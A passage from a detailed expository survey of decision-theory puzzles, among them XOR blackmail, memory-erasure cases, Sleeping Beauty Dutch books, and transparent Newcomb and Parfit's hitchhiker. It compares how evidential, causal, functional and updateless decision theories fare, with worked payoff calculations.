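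The result is different if the predictor can err and the agent knows everything about herself that the predictor used. She can then work out the forecast and infer from the letter alone whether the house is sound (if the forecast was that she would pay) or has termites (if it was that she would refuse). Her choice adds no evidence in either case, so she keeps her $1,000. An accurate predictor would usually foresee this and send her the letter only if she had termites. An EDT agent has this protection against a fallible predictor only if she knows herself as well as the predictor does.

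### What a predictor could extract

In *termite dilemma*, a short online entry, EY objects to the name "blackmail" because the predictor didn't put the termites there. The predictor also makes no threat, but the scheme can still be very profitable. According to EY, the predictor can write to every EDT agent in town who can afford $1,000, after checking that the house has no termites. Each agent pays, which makes the letter true. If the town has 10,000 EDT homeowners who can afford to pay, and 1% of them have termites, the predictor collects $9.9 million.

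The demand could be much larger. Once an EDT agent has the letter, she compares the price with the full $1,000,000, so she would pay $999,000. Before the predictor wrote, her expected loss from termites was only $10,000. In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, the agent is a wealthy stock-trading program that sees a 0.4% chance that a scandal at a company it has invested in will cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read its source code demands $100 million under the same rule. Under EDT, the program pays, so the researcher expects to collect $99.6 million, although the program's expected loss from the scandal was $600,000.

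To repeat the scheme on the same agent, the predictor needs a new threat. Once she has paid, she can be sure that the house had no termites, so a second letter about the same rumour wouldn't frighten her. But if each year brings a new 1% risk, the predictor can expect another $990 a year. An infallible predictor can use any rumour that she doesn't rule out completely, because refusing would still make her certain that it was true. A fallible predictor can't use a rumour that is too improbable. If forecasts are wrong 1% of the time and the chance of termites is one in a million, an agent who receives the letter and refuses has only about a one in 10,000 chance of having termites. Her expected loss is about $99, so she refuses to pay $1,000.

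The predictor can't get money from CDT or FDT agents by writing to them. EY notes that it might still write to some of them to build credibility with EDT agents, but it could honestly do so only if they had termites. Those agents would get a useful warning for free.

A reader commenting on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that such losses don't count against EDT, because blackmail is an attack and the followers of any decision theory would lose money to attackers who singled them out. But the predictor considers only whether people will pay, not which decision theory they follow, so the problem is fair by the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to Newcomb's problem. The commenter also observes that ransomware victims often pay and think themselves better off, but they pay to get their files back, while the homeowner gets only the news that she has no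 termites.

### Updating and conditioning

An EDT agent pays only because she both updates on the letter and treats her choice as evidence about termites. A CDT agent updates on the letter but doesn't treat her choice as evidence about termites, so she refuses. An updateless EDT agent treats her policy as evidence but doesn't update on the letter, and she also refuses. So XOR Blackmail doesn't show that it is a mistake for an agent to update, or to treat her choice or policy as evidence, since she can do either one without paying.

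Updateful FDT might show whether EDT goes wrong by updating on the letter or by treating the choice as evidence about termites. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" about XOR Blackmail, which implies that an updateful FDT agent refuses to pay. If they are right, an agent can update on the letter, recognise that the forecast depends on her decision function, and still refuse. EDT's mistake would then be treating the choice as evidence, and updatelessness would be only one way to avoid it.

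However, whether she refuses depends on the order in which she reasons. Suppose she first uses the letter to revise her probability of termites, then holds that probability fixed while she considers each output of her function. Paying looks like a waste of $1,000, so she refuses. Now suppose she first imagines that her function outputs "pay", with the forecast changing to match, and then takes into account that the letter has arrived. The letter could then have come only to a house without termites. If she imagines "refuse" in the same way, the letter could have come only to a house with termites, so she pays. Read in the standard way, the formula that MacDermott and colleagues give for updateful FDT follows the second order, but their claim about intuition seems to assume the first. So the case can't show what is wrong with EDT until someone specifies updateful FDT more exactly.

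An agent who updates might also refuse if the predictor makes the forecast by simulating her. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that she then can't tell whether she is the real homeowner or the simulation, and that this makes her reasoning "more updateless". Whether this leads her to refuse depends on how she assigns probabilities to the two possibilities. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation in which she reads the letter, and that she cares only about the real homeowner's money. If she gives each possible history its prior probability, however many times someone reads the letter in it, she expects to lose $10,990 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, so she refuses. If she instead counts each reading separately, a history in which both the simulation and the real homeowner read the letter counts double. She then expects to lose about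 $6,020 by paying and $19,800 by refusing, so she pays.

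## Paying to dilute bad news when memory is erased

A homeowner who might be a simulation doesn't know which of two places in the world she occupies. Isaacs and Levinstein use a similar uncertainty, about time rather than place, in Torture, a case against EDT that needs no predictor.

Kidnappers hold John captive and toss a fair coin out of his sight. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before that, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. After heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. (If he is already in the second round, he loses the dollar for nothing.) After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever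 he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

Under EDT John pays, even though paying can't affect a coin that has already landed. If he doesn't pay, the device works normally in both rounds, and a red light means a 0.9 probability of torture. If he pays, he also pays at any other red light, so the two rounds show either red then red, or green then red. With red then red, the probability is still 0.9, because the second light is rigged and adds no information to the first. With green then red, the two lights cancel out and the probability is 0.5. Unless John is sure that he is in the first round, he must average these figures, which gives a probability below 0.9.

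### Bright and dim lights

This reasoning assumes that John may treat "I see red now" as evidence about the coin. Some philosophers deny this because they hold that evidence about one's own position in the world shouldn't change one's beliefs about what the world is like. Michael Titelbaum named this view the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On this view, John learns only that he sees red at least once in the two rounds. The chance of that is 0.59, and the chance that he sees red at least once and the coin landed tails is 0.495. Both are the same whether or not he is a payer, because he can't pay until he has seen a red light. So his probability of torture is 0.495/0.59, or about 0.839, whether or not he pays, and he therefore keeps his dollar.

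Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis, and they mention an odd consequence of it. Suppose the device replaced each green flash with the sequence green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red. John would then be certain to see both colours, so under the thesis he would learn nothing about the coin from the flashes.

They also have a version of the case that doesn't depend on this dispute. A second fair coin determines whether the light is bright in the first round and dim in the second, or the reverse. John now never has the same experience twice, so when he sees a dim red light, he learns that he sees one at some point in the experiment, which is a fact about the world and not just about his place in it. He also always has two rounds, so the case avoids the main controversy in this area, over possibilities that contain different numbers of experiences.

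To reproduce their calculation, imagine 4,000 prisoners, with 1,000 for each combination of the two coins.

| First coin | Round with the dim light | Non-payers who see dim red | Payers who see dim red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | first | 900 | 900 |
| Tails | second | 900 | 990 |
| Heads | first | 100 | 100 |
| Heads | second | 100 | 190 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 2,180 |
| Share facing torture | | 1,800/2,000 = 0.9 | 1,890/2,180 ≈ 0.867 |

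Of the 990, 900 are payers who saw a bright red light in the first round and rigged the device. The other 90 saw green first and then red from a device that was working normally. Paying costs John at most $2 and lowers his probability of torture by 0.033, so under EDT he pays if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

Payers and non-payers differ only in the rows where the dim light comes second. If John pays at a dim light in the first round, he affects only the bright light that follows. His present payment therefore makes the dim red light less worrying only because it is evidence that he may already have paid at a bright one. This argument requires him to be certain that he treats bright and dim lights alike. If his choice at a dim light were no evidence about his choice at a bright one, the probability of torture would be the same whether he paid or not, and he would refuse.

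### Managing the news

Before the kidnappers toss the coin, John has a one-half chance of torture whether his policy is to pay or to refuse. If it is to pay, he sees 1.09 red lights on average and pays $1 for each, so the policy costs him an average of $1.09 without changing that chance. He therefore refuses under updateless EDT and UDT. He also refuses under FDT, because the output of his decision function has no effect on the coin, and under CDT, because his act has no effect on it.

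Isaacs and Levinstein think the case supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. They don't make the same charge against FDT, because its formula has the same form as CDT's, except that more things count as under the agent's influence.

Jeffrey says in *The Logic of Decision* that there is no effective difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news", a line quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Arif Ahmed has suggested that a truly ostrich-like theory would tell people to change their beliefs directly, for example with a pill that made everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, since learning that you have taken it is no evidence that things are fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but John's only reason to pay is still the evidence that paying gives him.

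They compare him to someone with migraines whose biotech company warns her a day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. Under EDT she doesn't buy this service, because she would have just as many migraines. But on the day a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had bought it. John is in the same position as she is on that day, and his payment is a sign that he has already bought the service.

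The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. The coin doesn't influence John's desires, and he wants evidence about his own earlier choice. However well he knows his motives, if he pays now, he can be certain that he paid at any earlier red light. Isaacs and Levinstein say the case also works if he is slightly less than certain. That seems right only if his present choice gives him evidence about the earlier one that he couldn't get by introspection. They grant that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict, but they reject such requirements for the reason Egan gave. For anyone who regards memory loss as a defect of rationality, they offer a version in which John has a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

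Their paper appears to have drawn no published reply so far. An obvious reply is that a prisoner who has seen a dim red light should compare himself with others who have seen one, and among these, a smaller share of payers face torture. But the payers lowered that share by adding false alarms to their own group. As many payers as non-payers face torture, and each payer has spent money, whereas one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get the million dollars.

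### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss self-locating belief through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

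Both sides have tried to settle the question with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. She ends up down 5 either way.

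A halfer who follows EDT avoids the loss by refusing the second bet. She regards taking it now as evidence that she takes it at every waking, so she expects it to gain her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that EDT halfers and CDT thirders are both safe from such bets. The halfer multiplies a bet's payoff by the number of wakings, while the thirder multiplies the probability, so they accept the same bets. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfers, argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

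Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that EDT loses this protection when Beauty's wakings can look different. In his variant, she always wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. A bookmaker offers her two bets:

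1. On Sunday, she may pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands on "grey".
2. At each waking in a white or black room, she may pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 overall whichever way the coin lands. If it lands on "grey", she gains 22 and loses 24. If it lands on "opposite", she loses 20 and gains 9 twice.

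The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so she takes it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Either it is Monday and a grey room will follow, or it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and she was in a black room yesterday. These are equally likely, and Conitzer expects halfers and thirders to agree on this, so the coin landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. Under EDT, she assumes that if she accepts here, she also accepts in the black room, and she values accepting at

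(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

She accepts, and in a black room she reasons the same way. A CDT agent counts only the present bet, values it at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and refuses.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased sample. In the white room, the EDT agent considers what she wins by accepting in black rooms. But being in the white room rules out the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money, a black room on Monday followed by a grey one. Before the experiment, that case is still possible, and the second bet loses 3 on average. Updateless EDT, UDT and FDT agents therefore take only the Sunday bet.

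An FDT agent who updated on the colour of the room would also lose. She would treat her choices in the white and black rooms as outputs of the same reasoning, arrive at the same figure of 4, and accept. She would lose because she updates on the colour while also counting what she does in the other room, regardless of whether evidence or logic connects the two choices.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in black rooms. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The link needn't be perfect, since with these payoffs Beauty accepts if doing so in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black one by more than a third. The argument needs only one case in which she loses, so while one could stipulate that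 a brain examination has found separate regions for decisions in white and black rooms, one could as easily stipulate that the colour has no influence on her decisions.

The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He could sleep, wake and forget alongside her and still offer the same bets, and she would accept them even if he told her his whole strategy in advance. Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, which replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes when the room would have been white and the other when it would have been black. He is less confident that a sure loss is irrational when two people share it. He also doubts that the argument applies where the agent's choice is evidence about a lesion or a predictor, so a more restricted form of EDT might survive the argument.

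The result doesn't vindicate CDT. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs a sure loss for CDT thirders in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem and combines it with Hitchcock's bets against CDT halfers. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some problems, none of a broad class of theories of self-locating belief would lead a CDT agent to the policy that was best ex ante.

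CDT's defenders may answer that such losses don't show irrationality. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* discusses a game in which CDT agents lose $5 and EDT agents gain $5 on average. It attributes the CDT agents' loss to their partners, who also follow CDT, since a CDT agent playing with an EDT agent would win $15 on average. An EDT agent can't excuse the loss in Conitzer's example this way, because refusing in the white room would leave her better off by 2 on average, whatever she does in the black room.

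### Betting against a perfect forecast

Frank Arntzenius's case against EDT involves no memory loss. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and argues that EDT violates this principle. Suppose the Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and an agent must bet on one team before each game:

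| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If it will win, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 and a bet on the Yankees wins $1. If it will lose, a bet on the Red Sox loses $1 and a bet on the Yankees loses $2. Under EDT, she bets on the Red Sox either way. But the Red Sox usually lose, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents.

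An updateless agent compares these averages before the predictor speaks and adopts the policy of always betting on the Yankees. FDT also recommends this, since the agent's reasoning has no influence on the game. (A policy that varied with the forecast would cause a different problem. If she planned to back the Yankees on hearing "win" and the Red Sox on hearing "lose", the predictor could say nothing true before a game that the Red Sox were going to win.)

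Ahmed and Huw Price replied in 2012 that Arntzenius's argument mixes two points of view, and Wells (2019) accepts their answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Before the forecast, the agent expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend it. EDT recommends it only after the forecast, when she expects it to do better. So EDT never recommends the bet while she expects it to do worse.

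Schwarz thinks this answer assumes what it needs to prove. Ahmed judges a choice by what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she chooses, using ordinary conditional probabilities, which is already EDT's standard. Schwarz would compare only agents for whom everything outside their control is the same, while advocates of FDT group together agents who have seen different things. He concedes that he can't defend his grouping without begging the question, and he doesn't think the others can defend theirs either.

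CDT doesn't clearly do better in this case. Wells points out that a CDT agent who expects to bet on the Yankees, and then hears that she will lose, must conclude that the Yankees will lose. That gives her a reason to switch to the Red Sox, but if she expects to switch, she has a reason to switch back. Like an EDT agent, she would pay a small fee beforehand to silence the predictor.

### Paying not to look

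Wells's own case combines a fair coin with a choice about whether to gather evidence. He starts from a simpler problem in which the agent may look inside Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, or pay to choose without looking. An EDT agent knows that she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw. With a 90% accurate predictor, she therefore expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Her payment at least affects a later choice, unlike John's. She still ends up richer on average than a CDT agent, so Wells doesn't count the problem against EDT.

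To remove that advantage, he uses a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on a fair coin toss. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and nobody would want to pay. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts her choice and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast is "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast is "pay". Otherwise the predictor sets the light by tossing another coin. The agent may look at the light before she chooses, or pay a $2,000 fee not to see it.

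Suppose the forecasts are 99% accurate. Under EDT, once she has seen the light, her choice becomes evidence about the contents of the box:

| What she sees | Value of paying for the box | Value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Light off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

She would pay for the box either way and lose an average of $2,000. She foresees this, so she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains an average of $1,000. UDT and FDT agents do the same, because the contents of the box don't depend on their policy.

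Wells argues that ending up poorer counts against EDT here because, unlike in Newcomb's problem, everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin flip determines what is in the box before the predictor does anything.

An EDT agent who could bind herself to a plan would choose the profitable one, which is to look and then take the box for free. So one might blame her loss on her inability to bind herself rather than on EDT. Wells answers that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, and they still make money. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells makes the related charge that EDT sometimes advises a person who should study for a test to make it rational for herself not to study.

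Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He distinguishes four problems that one could construct from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents but end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the main complaint, which is that EDT and CDT agents don't face the same choice at the first stage because they have different evidence. An EDT agent expects to follow EDT later, and a CDT agent expects to follow CDT. Weatherson replies that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them, so by this standard nobody could use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument in Newcomb's problem.

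In another of his cases, the two agents start with the same beliefs. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon who has accurately predicted her strategy hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. If her strategy is to say the same thing either way, the demon guesses at random.

| Coin and answer | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
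| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from "down", because the demon will have predicted it and guess correctly. She expects only 34 from "up", the average of 40 and 28. So she says "down" after tails, which means the demon always knows how the coin landed, and she averages 42. Someone who always says "up" averages 127, mostly because the demon sometimes guesses wrongly after heads. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends always saying "up", as does any theory that picks the best policy before the toss.

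Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently rely on average wealth, not that EDT is false. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, EDT would do better than Gallow's theory, even though neither agent considers the prize when deciding what to say after tails. He doesn't claim that relying on average wealth is inconsistent for defenders of theories like FDT, but he thinks those theories face other counterexamples, especially cases in which an agent knows that a usually reliable predictor has made a mistake.

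## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the hitchhiker in the desert

In Wells's first example, an EDT agent paid to avoid looking into Newcomb's opaque box because she knew she would take both boxes after looking. If both boxes are transparent, she can't avoid looking. She sees $1,000 in the small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the large one, then chooses whether to take both boxes or only the large one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006.

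In the original problem, an EDT agent takes one box because doing so is evidence that the million is there. When the boxes are transparent, she can already see whether it is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence. If the large box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. If it is empty, taking it alone is worth $0 and taking both is worth $1,000. She takes both boxes in either case, as a CDT agent does.

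Her act is still evidence about her policy, and her policy is evidence about what the predictor was likely to forecast. But she can tell the forecast from what is in the box, so learning more about her policy can't change her estimate of how much money it contains.

### What the predictor has to predict

When the large box is opaque, the predictor can be described as filling it if and only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. This description can fail when the box is transparent, because the forecast affects what the agent sees, which may affect what she does. MacDermott and colleagues consider an agent who takes one box only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it fills the box and she takes both. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and she takes only that one. Either forecast is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor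 is reliable.

The loose wording also fails for an agent who would take only the large box if she saw it full and both boxes if she saw it empty. Either forecast about her would come true, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether she finds a million dollars.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both difficulties with a more exact rule, which MacDermott and colleagues also use. The predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take that box alone *upon seeing it full*. Every policy specifies whether the agent would do this, and the predictor can forecast it with 99% accuracy for any policy.

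| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Correct forecast, loose wording | Expected payoff, exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | "one box" | $990,000 |
| take one | take both | either | $990,010 |
| take both | take both | "both boxes" | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | neither | $10,010 |

Christopher Meacham instead stipulated that agents may not follow policies that falsify the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues prefer a general rule that an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's policy and not on her act. If it depends on her act and she can see it before acting, the graph contains a loop. They add that backward causation isn't the source of the trouble, since even the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers find a full box is false of agents who take one box only when it is empty.

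In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price make a related complaint about Arntzenius's baseball bets, in which a predictor tells the agent, before she bets, whether she will win. They call the example "subtly incoherent", relying on Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. Defenders of EDT can't make the same complaint about the transparent boxes under the exact wording, because no policy makes the forecast impossible.

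### Why FDT and UDT leave the thousand

An EDT agent follows the policy in the third row of the table, and her expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

A UDT agent compares the four policies by her prior beliefs and chooses the one in the second row:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

When she then sees a full box, she takes only that box. She gets $10 more on average than someone who always takes one box, because she collects the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty.

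An FDT agent reaches the same figures after looking. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an observation doesn't change her probabilities but does change which output of her decision function she considers. When she sees a full box, she asks what would happen if her function returned "both boxes" for that input. The predictor would probably have foreseen this, and she would probably be looking at an empty box. She still trusts what she sees, but she judges the output by everything that depends on it, including the predictor's decision to fill the box.

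In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that FDT can evaluate an act solely by scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. With an infallible predictor, the FDT agent would judge taking both full boxes by imagining herself in front of an empty one. Schwarz thinks "if I took both boxes" can't mean this in ordinary English. He recommends that advocates of FDT instead talk about what would happen if FDT recommended taking both. This would make the theory clearer, but the agent would still not take the $1,000.

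MacDermott and colleagues say that to produce this result, the agent must choose a policy and also stop conditioning on what she has observed. This is because if she updates on seeing the million and then compares policies, taking both boxes is still worth $1,001,000 to her and taking one is worth $1,000,000.

### The hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, being left to die is equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

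Once an EDT agent reaches the city, she would keep the money, because news that she had paid would mean she was $1,000 poorer and no safer. If she knows this about herself in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. An FDT agent would pay, because the driver's decision depends on what her decision function outputs for someone who has arrived safely. A UDT agent would pay because paying on arrival is part of the best policy, judged by her prior.

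Suppose that the driver is equally good at recognising lies and honest promises. The averages are then

EU(keep the money) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

The difference is $979,010, the same as with the transparent boxes, because each payoff in the desert is $1,001,000 less than the corresponding payoff in the boxes problem. The $1,000,000 for leaving the small box becomes −$1,000 for paying, the $1,001,000 for taking both full boxes becomes $0, and the $1,000 that remains when the large box is empty becomes −$1,000,000.

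Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. They suggest that the details influence people's intuitions, since one story emphasises the forgone money and the other a death in the desert. Paying also seems morally right, because the driver has saved the hitchhiker's life. An EDT agent who valued keeping her word at more than $1,000 would pay without any change of theory. Schwarz favours a similar remedy for blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma, where he would build a successful agent by giving a CDT agent pride or concern for others. He accepts that such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but thinks such situations practically never arise.

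The driver can tell whether the hitchhiker believes she will pay, so self-knowledge is a disadvantage here, unlike in the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent who mistakenly believed she would pay could promise sincerely, reach the city, and keep her $1,000. She can promise honestly only if she is wrong about what she will do or has a reason to pay that EDT doesn't provide.

### Paying not to know

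Isaacs and Levinstein's "Optional Newcomb" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent chooses whether to learn what is in the large box. The box is opaque again, but the experimenters will tell her its contents unless she pays them $1. She then takes either the large box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast both decisions, and has put $1 million in the large box only if it expected her to take that box alone.

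An EDT agent knows that she will take both boxes if she learns what is in the large one, and only the large one if she doesn't. With 99% accuracy,

EU(pay) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999

EU(don't pay) = $11,000

so she pays. She would do $1 better still by keeping her dollar and taking only the large box whatever the experimenters told her, but she can't rely on herself to do that. (The forecast here covers her final choice, whatever she has learned, so the loose wording has returned. It does no harm for an EDT agent, who takes both boxes whichever contents she learns of.)

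Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for receiving information, because she can always ignore it. An EDT agent can't ignore it, because EDT requires her to condition on everything she has observed. Isaacs and Levinstein find Optional Newcomb less troubling than their own example of John, a prisoner who pays to make a red light less alarming. The agent in Optional Newcomb pays to prevent a choice she expects to regard as a mistake, whereas no later choice depends on John's payment.

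People often protect themselves from their later choices in this way. Someone on a diet may ask a waiter not to bring the dessert menu. But the dieter thinks of ordering dessert as a lapse, while the EDT agent can't think of taking both boxes that way, because her later self would have the same aims and more information, and would be applying EDT correctly. Paying the dollar makes sense if she knows she will follow EDT later, but that doesn't help to justify following it then. As with the termite letter, her best reply is that her two selves have different evidence and needn't agree.

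Schwarz gives a related argument in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*. A friend who had looked into the box would advise taking both boxes whatever it contained, and he thinks the agent should do what she knows a better-informed friend would advise. His general principle is that an agent who prefers A to B given every possible answer to some question should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. EDT violates this principle in the original Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who registered a choice of one box, then learned the contents and could switch for a small fee, would pay to switch. She therefore can't carry out the plan she prefers, which is to take one box and never switch.

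Arif Ahmed offers a counterexample in which a soldier can spend her money on armour or on drink before a battle, and a time traveller tells her whether she will survive. Armour is a waste of money if she will die, and she doesn't need it if she will survive. So she prefers the drink whichever answer she hears, although she should plainly buy the armour if she doesn't know. Schwarz isn't persuaded, because if she hears that she will die and decides against armour, she should think it likely that she will die of a wound the armour would have prevented, which gives her reason to reconsider. He suspects that people will disagree about this case along the same lines as they do about Newcomb's problem. FDT departs further from the friend's advice than EDT does, because an FDT agent can see the million for herself and still take only one box.

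### Better choices and better dispositions

Defenders of EDT can argue that UDT agents, who leave the $1,000 behind when they see a full box, end up richer only because they face better choices. About 9,900 of 10,000 UDT agents see a full box, compared with about 100 of 10,000 EDT agents. Among agents who see a full box, EDT agents get $1,000 more than UDT agents. Both get $1,000 when the box is empty.

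Schwarz illustrates this with a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. Likewise, he thinks that someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box don't face the same choice in any sense that matters. But the host responds to the theory people endorse, while the predictor responds only to how they would choose.

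A two-boxer can defend herself in the same way in the original problem, where one-boxers also face better choices. EDT's defenders therefore need to explain why the contents of the box make the choices different only when the agent can see them. Ahmed appeals, as in the baseball case, to what the agent can foresee from her evidence. Someone who sees an empty box can't foresee getting a million dollars from anything she could do. This separates the two problems as EDT requires, but it is again open to Schwarz's complaint that the standard presupposes EDT. In *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer Chloe arrives at a different test, on which the sign of rationality is the wealth agents create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with. By that test, taking both boxes seems right whether or not they are transparent.

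Even if it is good to be disposed to leave the thousand, it may not be rational to leave it. Schwarz treats the transparent boxes as one of several cases in which it would be better to be irrational. An engineer who expected her machine to face this predictor would want it to take one box. But whether she should build an FDT agent depends on what other situations it will face, since somebody might punish agents for using FDT.

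Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who foresees all this would want to be different. Before looking, an EDT agent would pay up to $979,010 to bind herself to leave the thousand. They think that if it is rational to make such a commitment, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had made it. They also imagine a parent choosing a decision theory for a daughter. They argue that everyone can agree it would be good news that she followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse.

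Some causal theorists accept that a rational agent may want to be bound to an act she would later reject, and EDT's defenders can say the same. Once in the city, the hitchhiker can be glad of whatever made the driver trust her and still have no reason to pay. But this reply is unlikely to satisfy people who are drawn to EDT because its followers predictably end up rich. *Can you control the past?*, which is more sympathetic to EDT than many philosophers are, suggests that attractive versions of EDT probably require something like following the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what she now knows. Such a version would be close to updateless EDT, which takes only the full box.

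### As the predictor's errors become rarer

Let e be the probability that the predictor errs. Before the agent looks, the policies are worth

EU(take both) = $1,000 + $1,000,000e

EU(take one if full, both if empty) = $1,000,000 − $999,000e

The UDT agent's advantage is therefore $999,000 − $1,999,000e, which approaches $999,000 as e approaches zero. It is $979,010 when e is 1%, $997,001 when e is 0.1%, and about $998,998 when e is one in a million.

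Once the agent has seen a full box, taking both is better by $1,000, however small the predictor's error rate e is. But an EDT agent's chance of ever being in that position equals e. If e is one in a million, the prospect of collecting the extra $1,000 is worth a tenth of a cent to her beforehand. The consequences of keeping the same policy are much harder to accept in a case with the same structure where certain death is at stake.

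If e is exactly zero and the agent is certain of this, an agent following EDT who sees a full box takes it alone and gets the million. She can infer that she won't take both boxes, because otherwise the predictor would have left the large one empty. Taking both therefore has probability zero, and EDT leaves it out of the comparison. Likewise, a hitchhiker who was certain that her driver never erred would conclude in the city that she was going to pay, and would pay. Under the chicken rule, the agent's certainty that she won't take both boxes would make her take them, so the predictor would leave the large box empty. Without that rule, even a one-in-a-billion chance of error would make her take both again, provided that she isn't already certain she won't.

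## The box with the bomb

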